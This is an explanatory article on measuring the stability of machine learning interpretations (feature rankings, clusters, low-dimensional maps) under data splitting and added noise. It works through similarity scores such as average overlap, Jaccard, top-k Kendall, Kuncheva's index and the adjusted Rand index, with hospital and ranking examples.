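# Testing the stability of machine learning interpretations with data splitting and added noise

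## What it means for an interpretation to be stable

In machine learning, an interpretation is a human-readable output drawn from a fitted model or directly from data. It may be a ranking of the features (input variables) that a model relies on, a division of the observations into clusters, a two-dimensional map of data with many more dimensions, or a circuit, a small part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour. An interpretation is stable if it stays much the same when the data or the algorithm changes slightly at random. Researchers test stability by making such changes repeatedly and comparing the resulting interpretations. Usually they either train on a different random part of the data each time or add random numbers to the data.

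*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) defines interpretable machine learning broadly, as the use of machine learning to give people understandable insights into the data, the learned model or the model's output. This definition includes clustering, although most of the literature deals only with explaining predictions. The review gives a good example of why clustering should count. Researchers who clustered gene expression data found genomic subtypes of breast cancer, which led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease. People who act on such interpretations need to know whether a slightly different sample of patients would have given different subtypes.

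### Kinds of interpretation

A global interpretation describes a model as a whole, for instance how much each feature matters across all its predictions. A local interpretation covers a single prediction or a small region of inputs, such as the features that led a model to flag one patient. Adding up local scores can produce global ones. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) sums them over every observation in the training set to get one ranking per model.

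An intrinsic interpretation comes straight from the fitted model, while a post-hoc interpretation needs a second technique, which the analyst applies after fitting the model. Model-specific techniques work for only one type of model, and model-agnostic techniques work for any. The borders between these categories are a little fuzzy, but the label doesn't matter much for a stability test. For example, Allen and colleagues class the importance scores of decision trees as post-hoc, while Gan and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier review, class them as intrinsic.

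Feature importance is a score for how much a feature contributes to a model's predictions, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The common ways to compute it are:

- **Linear coefficients.** A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute size of each weight serves as its importance, provided that the features share a scale. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights and shrinks them all. The lasso penalises the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, so it selects features as it fits.
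- **Tree importance.** A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time. A feature's importance is the total drop in prediction loss at the splits that use it, averaged over the trees if the model is a random forest (a large collection of randomised trees).
- **Permutation importance.** The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the observations, which breaks its link with the outcome, and records how far the fitted model's accuracy falls.
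- **Shapley values.** These come from cooperative game theory. A feature's score for one prediction is the average change in the model's output when that feature joins a set of others, taken over all the orders in which the features could join.
- **Gradient attributions.** For a neural network, the derivative of the output with respect to each input measures how sensitive the output is to that input. A saliency map uses the derivative at the input itself. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled.

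### Five notions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a hospital trains a random forest on the records of 1,000 patients to predict who will be readmitted within a month. The importance scores put previous admissions first, age second and blood pressure third. A colleague who doubts this ranking could be asking several different questions, and Gan and colleagues separate five properties that might be at issue:

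- *Reproducibility*: the same pipeline gives the same result when someone reruns it on the same data. The analyst runs the script again on the same 1,000 records and gets the same ranking.
- *Replicability*: the code and pipeline are easy to run on unseen data. A second hospital can run the script on its own records without rewriting it.
- *Reliability*: the result is close to the ground truth. Previous admissions, age and blood pressure really are the features that matter most, in that order.
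- *Generalizability*, or predictability: similar results appear on unseen data. Records from 1,000 new patients lead to a similar ranking.
- *Stability*: the result hardly moves under random perturbations of the data or the algorithm. The analyst drops 300 patients at random, retrains, and finds the same features at the top.

Researchers use these terms differently. Many scientists would use "replicability" for what the list calls generalizability, and the statistician Yu (2013) noted in *Stability* that "reproducibility" means different things to different people. Gan and colleagues are not fully consistent either. In their appendix, they call an interpretation reliable if new data from the same distribution lead to a similar one, which is closer to generalizability than to truth.

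An interpretation can be reproducible without being stable. A random forest draws random numbers while it trains, and if the analyst fixes the seed of the random number generator, every rerun gives an identical ranking. Yet removing 300 patients could still move age from second place to ninth. An interpretation can also be stable without being reliable. A faulty script that always lists the features in alphabetical order would pass any stability test, even though its output would have nothing to do with readmission.

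The hospital wants a reliable interpretation but has no direct way to measure reliability. The analyst can check predictions by holding some patients back and comparing their predicted readmissions with the actual ones, but the records contain no true feature importances to check a ranking against. Gan and colleagues study stability for this reason. Researchers rarely observe a true interpretation, so they use a proxy they can compute. If rankings from two random parts of the same data put different features first, at most one has the right feature in first place, but even if they agree, both could be wrong.

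Good predictions do not guarantee a reliable interpretation. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) imagined two colleagues who fit different models to the same data. Each runs the standard checks and is satisfied with the fit, but the two models give different pictures of how the inputs relate to the response. Yu makes a more practical argument from brain imaging. The experimenter has to judge whether a volunteer spends two hours in the scanner or ten minutes less, within the limits of money and the volunteer's patience. A scientific conclusion shouldn't depend on that choice, so it should still hold after removing a small share of the data.

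### The procedure in five steps

Nearly all the tests follow one recipe.

1. **Perturb.** Make a slightly changed copy of the data, for example by drawing 70% of the observations at random without replacement, or by adding a random number with mean zero to each value.
2. **Refit.** Train the model again from scratch on the changed copy. This should include every choice that depends on the data, such as the strength of the lasso's penalty. If the analyst makes that choice once, on the full data, all the refitted models share it and may look more alike than they should.
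3. **Interpret.** Compute the ranking, clusters or map from the new fit.
4. **Compare pairs.** Repeat the first three steps $R$ times. Each run is a replicate. Score how well the interpretations agree for every pair of replicates.
5. **Average** the scores over all pairs.

If $I_r$ is the interpretation from replicate $r$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical interpretations, the result is

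$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \mathrm{sim}(I_r, I_s).$$

Gan and colleagues used 100 replicates, which make 4,950 pairs. Three are enough to do by hand. Say the hospital's analyst drops a random 300 patients three separate times, retrains each time, and writes down the top three features:

| Place | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous admissions | previous admissions | kidney function |
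| 2 | age | kidney function | previous admissions |
| 3 | blood pressure | age | weight |

The simplest measure of agreement is the fraction of the top three features that two replicates share. Replicates 1 and 2 share previous admissions and age, so they score 2/3. Replicates 1 and 3 share only previous admissions, so they score 1/3. Replicates 2 and 3 share previous admissions and kidney function, so they also score 2/3. The average is 5/9, about 0.56.

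Whether 0.56 is a good score depends on how many features the model has. With twenty features, two top threes picked at random would overlap by 0.15 on average, so these rankings agree far better than chance. With only five features, random picks would overlap by 0.6, and a score of 0.56 would be no better than chance. The average also hides a difference between the features, since previous admissions made the top three every time, while blood pressure and weight made it only once each. An analyst who mainly cares about previous admissions therefore has a more stable result than the average implies.

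All of this measures within-method stability, the agreement between interpretations that one method gives on different replicates. The same measures can be used for between-method stability, the agreement between interpretations that two methods give on the same replicate, such as the random forest's ranking and a lasso's. A method can give very similar interpretations across replicates that still differ from those of every other method.

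Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, ran an early version of this test on ten public datasets. They used five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and trains on nine at a time, and compared every pair of the resulting 50 models per setting by the features they used. They also distinguished the stability of a model's form from the stability of its predictions, since two models can use different features and still predict alike when some features are redundant. Linear models were the most stable, and decision trees were among the least stable. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure, because ridge regression, one of their linear models, gives almost every feature a non-zero weight, so the set of features it "uses" can hardly change.

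### A different test with the same name

Some papers on the "stability" or "robustness" of explanations keep the trained model fixed, change one input slightly, and check whether the explanation of that prediction changes. If $f_D$ is the model trained on data $D$, a refitting test compares the interpretation of $f_D$ with that of $f_{D'}$, where $D'$ is a perturbed copy of $D$. A fixed-model test compares the explanation of $f_D$ at an input $x$ with its explanation at $x + \delta$.

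The best-known fixed-model test is in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017; published at AAAI in 2019). They took 512 images that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for changes, too small for a person to notice, that altered the importance map as much as possible without altering the label. These deliberate attacks worked on all three attribution methods they tried, though integrated gradients was the most resistant. When they instead moved every pixel value up or down by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure overstates the change, because an exact count of shared pixels treats a near miss as a complete miss, and Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

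They attribute the fragility to the network's curvature. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The saliency map can therefore describe the network's sensitivity correctly at both points and still differ between them, because the sensitivity itself differs. A linear model $w^\top x$ has no curvature, so its gradient is $w$ at every input and it passes this test perfectly.

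That same linear model may do badly in a refitting test, because $w$ depends on the training data. If two features are nearly identical, a lasso can put its weight on one in one replicate and on the other in the next. Conversely, a global ranking may stay stable across refits while the map for a single image is unstable under the fixed-model test. A good result on one test is therefore no evidence about the other. The fixed-model test suits someone explaining one decision of a deployed system, while the refitting test suits someone who wants to learn about the world from data.

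### Where the idea came from

Statisticians were resampling data long before machine learning. Yu traces subsampling to 1946, the jackknife (which leaves out a little of the data at a time) to 1949 and the bootstrap (which samples observations with replacement) to 1979. In the 1990s Breiman drew attention to instability as a problem for prediction. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1994) trained a model on many bootstrap copies of the data and averaged the predictions, which he found helps when the underlying method is unstable. In *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, Breiman (1995) called a regression procedure stable if small changes in the data do not change its equations drastically. By that standard, ridge regression is very stable, but picking a best subset of features is not. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) noted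 that changing a single observation can change the best subset. He proposed adding random noise to the responses, refitting many times and averaging. Resampling and added noise, both now used to test interpretations, were therefore already in use, but to reduce instability rather than to measure it. Averaging also makes a model harder to interpret because, as Yu notes, the averaged model is no longer sparse.

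Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, published in its final form in 2010, used resampling to decide which features to trust. They run a selection method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data, count how often it picks each feature, and keep the features whose counts pass a cut-off. Under certain assumptions, this limits the expected number of false picks. Biologists needed such a method because earlier studies had found that lists of "important" genes changed from sample to sample. To test theirs on data where most genes were known to be noise, Meinshausen and Bühlmann took 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes and shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

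Yu then argued that scientific conclusions in general should be stable, always relative to a stated aim and a stated perturbation. Her example was a set of lasso models that predicted brain activity from films. The models predicted well, but the features they selected were too unstable to interpret. When her group took stability into account in choosing the penalty, the models needed 60% fewer features and lost 1.3% of their predictive performance. In *Veridical Data Science* (2019), Yu and Kumbier made stability one of three principles of data analysis, alongside predictability and computability. Gan and colleagues describe their 2025 study as the first systematic, large-scale test of popular global interpretations on tabular data to cover both supervised tasks, which have an outcome to predict, and unsupervised tasks, which do not.

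## Scoring how far two interpretations agree

The stability formula averages a similarity, $\mathrm{sim}(I_r, I_s)$, over all pairs of replicates, but does not specify how to measure it. The choice matters because the same two rankings can score 0.39 on one common measure and 0.67 on another.

### Rankings

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, gives a small example that works for every ranking score. Two runs of an algorithm put ten numbered features in these orders:

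| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ranking B | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The classical measures compare whole lists. Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in the two lists, and Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each item moves. Both give a swap of places 1 and 2 the same weight as a swap of places 9 and 10. People who interpret a model mostly care about the top of the list, so Gan and colleagues compare only the first $k$ places, using three scores.

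The simplest is the top-$k$ Jaccard similarity, the number of features that both top-$k$ sets contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

$$J@k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}.$$

At $k = 3$ the sets are {9, 7, 2} and {3, 7, 9}. They share two of four distinct features, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. The order within the top three doesn't affect the score. In *Comparing Top k Lists*, a paper about search engine results, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) object to plain set overlap because it would rate two top-ten lists as very close even if one were the exact reverse of the other. They propose comparing the lists at every depth up to $k$ and combining the results.

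Average overlap (AO) does this. At each depth $d$ it takes the share $o_d = |A_d \cap B_d|/d$ of the top $d$ features that the two rankings have in common, and then it averages the shares:

$$AO@k = \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_k}{k}.$$

Rankings A and B have different features in first place, so the share of features they have in common at depth 1 is 0. At depth 2 they share feature 7, which gives 1/2, and at depth 3 they share features 7 and 9, which gives 2/3. The average overlap (AO) is the mean of these three values, 0.39. If two top-ten lists contain the same features in opposite orders, their Jaccard similarity is 1 but their AO is 0.35.

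AO weights the first few places heavily, because a feature that is first in both rankings counts again at every later depth. With $k = 10$, a feature that is first in both rankings adds 0.29 to the score, while one that is tenth in both adds 0.01.

The third score adapts Kendall's distance to lists that don't contain the same items. Fagin and colleagues go through every pair of features that appear in at least one of the two top-$k$ lists and charge a cost:

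- If both lists contain both features, the cost is 0 when the order is the same and 1 when it is opposite.
- If one list contains both features and the other contains only one of them, the shorter information still implies an order, since the missing feature must rank lower. The cost is 1 if the orders conflict and 0 if they don't.
- If each list contains a different one of the two features, the orders must conflict, and the cost is 1.
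- If one list contains both features and the other contains neither, nobody can tell whether the orders conflict. The cost is a penalty $c$ between 0 and 1, which the analyst chooses. (Fagin and colleagues write $p$ for it.) They call $c = 0$ optimistic and $c = 1/2$ neutral.

In the example, the top threes contain features 9, 7, 2 and 3, which make six pairs. Features 9 and 7 appear in both lists in opposite orders, which adds 1 to the distance. Ranking B has 3 ahead of both 7 and 9, but A's top three leaves it out, which adds 2. Feature 2 is only in A's top three and feature 3 only in B's, which adds 1. The other two pairs agree, so the distance is 4. Two lists with no features in common would be $k^2 + ck(k-1)$ apart, which is 12 for $k = 3$ and $c = 1/2$. Dividing the distance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of $1 - 4/12 = 0.67$.

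Gan and colleagues give the formula for the top-$k$ Kendall distance but describe a score between −1 and 1 where higher means more stable, so they must have converted the distance somehow. They also write that top-$k$ Kendall only considers whether the two sets contain the same elements. That is true of Jaccard, but their Kendall formula also penalises a reversed order.

Fagin and colleagues show that this distance violates the triangle inequality. The top-two lists (1, 2) and (1, 3) are 1 apart, and (1, 3) and (3, 4) are 2 apart, but (1, 2) and (3, 4) are $4 + 2c$ apart, more than the 3 the inequality allows. This doesn't matter for a stability test, which only averages distances between pairs of replicates and never uses two distances to bound a third.

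### Chance levels

As with the hospital's top threes, these scores mean little without a chance level, the score that two unrelated rankings would get on average. For AO, a short calculation gives it. (The chance levels for AO and for maps are derivations made here, not results from Gan and colleagues' paper.)

Suppose that both rankings put $p$ features in a random order. Each of the $d$ features at the top of the first ranking has a chance of $d/p$ of being in the top $d$ of the second. The expected number of shared features is therefore $d^2/p$, and the expected share is $d/p$. Averaging over the depths gives

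$$E[AO@k] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{d}{p} = \frac{k+1}{2p}, \qquad k \le p.$$

Gan and colleagues base their main results for feature importance on AO with $k = 10$, where the chance level is $5.5/p$. This is 0.42 for their Wine dataset, which has 13 features, 0.09 for an online news dataset with 59, and about 0.001 for a genomics dataset with 4,088. Jaccard similarity is also high by chance when there are few features. Two top-10 lists from 13 features must share at least seven, and random ones have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.63.

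To put datasets of different sizes on one scale, an analyst can subtract the chance level and divide by the room above it:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

After rescaling, unrelated rankings average 0 and identical ones still score 1. For example, an AO of 0.90 on the Wine data would rescale to $(0.90 - 0.42)/(1 - 0.42) = 0.83$. Logistic ridge regression got an AO of 0.806 on PANCAN, a tumour dataset with measurements of 13,244 genes, and rescaling leaves that score practically unchanged. The gap between the two scores therefore shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02. AO does not already include this kind of correction, although one table in the 2025 study labels it "Adjusted Overlap". The appendix uses the usual name.

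Rescaling doesn't make the different scores interchangeable. For Kuncheva's two rankings, with $k = 3$, $p = 10$ and $c = 1/2$, they come out like this:

| Score | Raw | Chance level | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction of the top three | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Average overlap | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Top-$k$ Kendall, as a similarity | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

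AO is lowest because the rankings disagree about first place. The rescaled value in the first row, 0.52, is Kuncheva's own index. Kuncheva starts from the general form (observed − expected)/(maximum − expected) and applies it to the number of shared features $r$ in two sets of size $k$. The expected number is $k^2/p$ and the maximum is $k$, so

$$I_C = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p} = \frac{rp - k^2}{k(p-k)}.$$

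With $r = 2$ this is $(20 - 9)/21 = 0.52$. The index can vary widely with the choice of $k$. For the same two rankings, it is −0.11, 0.38, 0.52, 0.17 and 0.60 as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. Reporting only one value of $k$ could make the rankings appear to agree fairly well or not at all, so it seems better to report several.

A correction for chance is also less informative when the number of features is very large, because random choice from thousands of features produces so little agreement that it is easy to exceed. A method that always separated twenty relevant genes in PANCAN from the other 13,224, and then ranked those twenty at random, would have an expected AO of $11/40 = 0.28$. That is hundreds of times the chance level of 0.0004, although the order of the top ten would be random.

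### What a stability measure should satisfy

By early 2018 the literature contained at least 15 measures of the stability of feature selection, in which an algorithm picks a set of features rather than ranking them. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, repeat an earlier warning that researchers with so many measures to choose from may drift towards whichever makes their own algorithm look most stable. To narrow the choice, they require five properties:

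1. *Fully defined.* The measure works for any collection of feature sets, including sets of different sizes. The lasso needs this, since it may keep eight features in one replicate and eleven in the next.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* The score falls as the selection of features becomes more variable across replicates.
3. *Bounds.* The highest and lowest possible scores don't depend on the number of features in the data or in the sets.
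4. *Maximum only for identical sets.* The score reaches its maximum if all the sets are the same, and in no other case.
5. *Correction for chance.* Random selection gets the same expected score however many features it selects.

None of the 15 measures has all five properties. Jaccard and four other simple overlap measures lack only the fifth, correction for chance. When Nogueira and colleagues selected $k$ of ten features at random 100 times, the uncorrected Dice score rose steadily with $k$, while Kuncheva's index stayed near 0. But Kuncheva's index only works for sets of equal size, and some extensions to unequal sizes lose other properties. One gives a perfect score even if half the replicates select one more feature than the other half.

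Their own measure starts from how often each feature gets selected. If $q_f$ is the share of the $R$ replicates that select feature $f$, the variance of its selection is $s_f^2 = \frac{R}{R-1}q_f(1-q_f)$. This is 0 for a feature that every replicate selects, or that none does. The measure compares the average variance with its expected value under random selection:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{p}\right)},$$

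where $\bar k$ is the average size of the selected sets. In the hospital example, three replicates produced top threes that shared 0.56 of their features on average. Previous admissions appeared in all three and contributes no variance. Age, blood pressure, kidney function and weight each appeared once or twice, for a variance of 1/3 apiece. With twenty features in total, the average variance is 0.067, random selection would give 0.128, and $\hat\Phi$ is 0.48. With only five features it would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

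When all the sets have the same size, $\hat\Phi$ equals Kuncheva's index averaged over all pairs, but it is faster to compute because the work grows linearly with the number of replicates rather than quadratically. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between several raters, with the replicates treated as raters who sort features into "selected" and "not selected". Nogueira and colleagues use this equivalence to derive confidence intervals and a test of whether two algorithms differ in stability. The intervals cover the uncertainty from running a limited number of replicates, but not how much the score would change on a newly collected dataset.

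They also borrow a scale for kappa, on which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and above 0.75 are excellent. This is a rule of thumb for chance-corrected scores, so it doesn't apply to raw AO or Jaccard scores.

Spearman's rho is the correlation between two sets of ranks. In *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability of Feature Rankings*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove that it is the natural measure for complete rankings when the analyst merges them by averaging each feature's rank. Unrelated rankings have an expected rho of 0, so rho needs no correction for chance. Kuncheva's two rankings have a rho of 0.62, which indicates more agreement than AO does because rho gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top.

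### Clusters

Cluster labels are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one replicate may be cluster 2 in the next, and counting how many observations keep their label does not reliably measure agreement. Most scores instead use pairs of observations, and count a pair as agreement if it is together in both replicates or apart in both.

Suppose one replicate divides six patients into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another divides them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Only patient c has moved. Of the 15 possible pairs of patients, the first clustering puts 6 together and the second puts 7 together. Four pairs are together in both clusterings and 6 are apart in both, so the clusterings agree on 10 of 15 pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.67.

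The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance, with the same general form as Kuncheva's index. If the second clustering kept its cluster sizes but assigned patients to them at random, each pair would land together with probability 7/15, so the expected number of pairs together in both is $6 \times 7/15 = 2.8$. The ARI takes the average of 6 and 7 as the maximum:

$$ARI = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} = 0.32.$$

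Moving one of the six patients lowered the score by two thirds, a drop that reflects the very small dataset as well as the index. If the two replicates cluster different random subsets of the data, Gan and colleagues compute the score only on the observations in both subsets.

They also report three other scores. The Fowlkes–Mallows index treats one clustering as a prediction of the other. For the pairs that each clustering puts together, it takes the share that the other clustering also puts together, here 4/6 and 4/7. The index is the geometric mean of these two shares, 0.62. It is not corrected for chance, so even the 2.8 shared pairs expected by chance would give a score of 0.43.

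Mutual information measures how much knowing a patient's cluster in one replicate tells an analyst about the patient's cluster in the other:

$$MI = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j)\,\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)},$$

where $p(i,j)$ is the share of patients in cluster $i$ of the first clustering and cluster $j$ of the second. In the example it is 0.32 with natural logarithms. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (whether each cluster in one division draws its members from a single cluster in the other) and completeness (the same in the opposite direction). This amounts to dividing the mutual information by the average entropy of the two clusterings, and it gives 0.48.

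Two of the four scores can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Gan and colleagues give for all of them. The ARI goes below 0 when two clusterings agree less than chance would predict. The maximum of unnormalised mutual information depends on the clusters, and is 0.69 for two clusters of equal size and 2.08 for eight, so its values can't be compared across datasets. The ARI is the only one of the four that corrects for chance, and they use it for their main results on clusters.

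### Low-dimensional maps

The coordinates of a map are arbitrary too, since many methods may rotate or flip the picture from one run to the next. What a reader takes from a map is mostly which observations lie near each other. Gan and colleagues therefore propose a score based on nearest neighbours, the NN-Jaccard-AUC:

1. For each observation, find its $K$ nearest neighbours in both maps and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.
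2. Average this over all observations.
3. Repeat for values of $K$ from 1 to $N$, the number of observations, and plot the average against $K$.
4. Take the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis scaled to length 1.

Suppose patient a's neighbours in one map of five patients are, from nearest to farthest, b, c, d, e, and in another map they are c, b, e, d. With one neighbour, the sets {b} and {c} have a similarity of 0. With two it is 1, because both sets contain b and c. With three it is 2/4, and with all four it has to be 1. The average height of a's curve is 0.63. Gan and colleagues use 50 values of $K$ and, for datasets with more than 500 observations, average over a random 500 to save time. They call the result a receiver operating characteristic curve, but it only resembles one, since neither axis is an error rate.

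Every such curve ends at 1, whatever the maps look like, because a neighbourhood of everybody is always the same. This lifts the chance level. If two maps have nothing to do with each other and each neighbourhood contains a share $x = K/N$ of a large dataset, the two sets have about $x^2N$ observations in common and $(2x - x^2)N$ between them. Their Jaccard similarity is then about $x/(2-x)$, and the area is

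$$\int_0^1 \frac{x}{2-x}\,dx = 2\ln 2 - 1 \approx 0.39.$$

After correcting for the chance area of 0.39, an NN-Jaccard-AUC of 0.60 becomes $(0.60 - 0.39)/(1 - 0.39)$, or about 0.35. About four fifths of the chance area comes from neighbourhoods that contain more than half the dataset, and hardly anyone reads a map at that scale. Gan and colleagues considered AO for this purpose and rejected it because the nearest few neighbours would dominate the score. That might be an advantage for someone who uses the map to find small groups.

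They also score maps by clustering the observations in the reduced space and comparing the clusters using the same four scores as before. This tests a coarser property, since a cluster can keep its members while their positions inside it change completely.

### Ties

Some importance methods give most features a score of exactly zero. The lasso does this by design, and a decision tree gives zero to every feature it never splits on. If fewer than ten features have nonzero scores, a top-ten list must include some of the zeros. Many sorting routines leave tied items in column order, so the zero-scored features in the earliest columns fill the remaining places in every replicate.

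Suppose a lasso on 100 features keeps three in each of two replicates, with no overlap between the two sets. The other features tie at zero, and if ties are ranked by column order and none of the six kept features is in the first seven columns, those seven columns fill places 4 to 10 both times. The Jaccard similarity at $k = 10$ is then 7/13, or 0.54, and AO is 0.37, against a chance level of 0.06. Both scores reflect only the order of the columns. An isolated high score is worth checking for this effect. For example, permutation importance with a random forest had an AO above 0.9 on a DNA sequencing dataset where all the other methods stayed below 0.3.

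An analyst can break ties at random, separately in each replicate, so that tied features agree only by chance. The analyst can also drop the zeros and compare the selected sets with $\hat\Phi$, which allows the sets to differ in size.

A third possibility is a version of Kendall's distance for rankings with ties. As *Partial rankings* (2018) describes, it adds 1 for each pair in opposite orders and a penalty for each pair tied in only one of the rankings. According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), this version is a metric if the penalty is between 0.5 and 1, but the ordinary Kendall distance is not a metric on tied rankings. The distance still has to be compared with the level expected by chance. With a penalty of 0.5, the distance between the two lasso replicates is 294, only 6% of the 4,950 pairs of features, because nearly all the pairs are tied at zero in both.

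### Near-duplicate features

The scores above can also understate agreement when two features carry almost the same information, as genes from the same biological process often do. With correlated features, one replicate commonly picks the first and another picks the second, and all the scores count this swap as complete disagreement. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) argue in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* that such a selection is stable because the algorithm chooses the same information each time.

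Their measures give credit for these swaps. The analyst first sets a threshold $\theta$ for how similar two features must be to count as exchangeable. For each pair of selected sets $V_i$ and $V_j$, the measure pairs off the features that only one set contains with similar features that only the other contains, and adds the number of matches, $\mathrm{Adj}$, to the ordinary overlap. It then corrects for chance in the familiar way:

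$$\frac{|V_i \cap V_j| + \mathrm{Adj} - E}{\sqrt{|V_i||V_j|} - E},$$

where $E$ is the expected value of $|V_i \cap V_j| + \mathrm{Adj}$ for random sets of the same sizes. The final score is the average over all pairs of sets.

In one test, seven features form three groups of near-duplicates: 1, 2 and 3; 4 and 5; 6 and 7. Suppose one replicate selects features 1 and 4 and the next selects 2 and 4. They share one feature out of two, so the unadjusted score is 0.30 after correction for chance. The score is the same if the second replicate selects 6 and 4, although feature 6 has little to do with feature 1. The score adjusted for near-duplicates is 1 in the first case and −0.09 in the second. The second score is negative because random sets also contain near-duplicates of each other, which raises the expected overlap from 0.57 to 1.08 out of a maximum of 2, slightly above the observed overlap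 of 1.

This approach has drawbacks. The threshold is one more choice that can change the result. The chance level depends on which features in the dataset resemble each other, so no general formula exists and the analyst has to estimate it by drawing many random sets. Finding the largest possible number of matches can also be slow when there are many features. Bommert and Rahnenführer offer three faster approximations. When they computed the measures for all 16,384 pairs of sets in the seven-feature test, the exact version and the three approximations gave almost identical values.

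Even the adjusted measures only account for one-for-one swaps. If two features together carry the same information as three quite different ones, the score still counts the two sets as different. The adjustment also doesn't suit every purpose. Either of two nearly identical genes will do for prediction, but a biologist who plans to switch one of them off in an experiment needs to know which one matters, so the unadjusted score describes that situation better.

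## Repeated data splitting as a test

The simplest way to perturb a dataset is to leave part of it out. Gan and colleagues did this for every kind of interpretation they tested. For a ranking from the hospital's 1,000 patients, each of their 100 replicates would draw 700 patients at random without replacement as the training part. The split fraction $f$, the share of observations in the training part, is then 0.7. The analyst refits the model on the 700 and, if it is a lasso, chooses the penalty by five-fold cross-validation within them, so each inner fit uses 560 patients. The other 300 form the test part, which is used only to measure prediction accuracy. The final score is the usual average over all 4,950 pairs of rankings.

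The main drawback is computing time. Gan and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than 12 hours for a single repeat, since 100 repeats at 12 hours each would take 50 days on one machine. This limit affected permutation importance and Shapley values on high-dimensional datasets, so the results for those datasets cover fewer methods.

Analysts also use other schemes:

- Half-sampling draws 500 patients without replacement, so $f = 0.5$.
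- The bootstrap makes 1,000 draws with replacement. On average about 632 different patients get in, some of them several times.
- Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 900 patients at a time. Every patient sits out exactly once, but a round gives only ten replicates.
- The jackknife, in its usual form, leaves out one patient at a time, which gives 1,000 training sets of 999 patients each.

A bootstrap sample can include the same patient more than once. If the analyst chooses a lasso's penalty by cross-validation within that sample, copies of one patient can land in both the training and test folds. The lasso is then tested partly on patients used to fit it, so the chosen penalty tends to be too weak. Splitting the data without replacement avoids this.

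### How much data two replicates share

Two 70% training subsamples of the same data overlap heavily. Each patient has a 0.7 chance of entering each subsample, so a 0.49 chance of entering both. On average, 490 of the 1,000 patients are in both subsamples, 210 are only in the first, 210 are only in the second and 90 are in neither. The shared patients therefore make up an average of 70% of each subsample.

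In software engineering, *A Novel Dataset-Similarity-Aware Approach for Evaluating Stability of Software Metric Selection Techniques* (Khoshgoftaar, Wang and colleagues, 2012) objects that random subsamples overlap to an unknown degree, and proposes an algorithm that produces two subsets of equal size with a chosen overlap. The unknown overlap is a minor problem for a dataset as large as the hospital's, where about 95% of pairs of subsamples share between 477 and 503 patients. It matters a bit more for a dataset like Gan and colleagues' riboflavin data, which has 71 observations, because two subsamples of 50 usually share between 32 and 39.

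Fixing the overlap between subsets is more useful for finding out how overlap affects the stability score. Khoshgoftaar and colleagues tried 19 feature selection methods on 16 datasets of software measurements and found that the degree of overlap affects stability. *Stability of Filter- and Wrapper-Based Feature Subset Selection* (Wald, Khoshgoftaar and Napolitano, 2013) followed up with 15 methods, 13 datasets and four levels of overlap, and found that measured stability rose with overlap. The shared observations may not be the only reason, because a test that uses as much data as possible also trains on larger subsets as the overlap rises. If two subsets of equal size have a fraction $c$ of their observations in common, each can contain at most $n/(2-c)$ of the $n$ observations, which is half the data when they share nothing and 83% when they share 80%.

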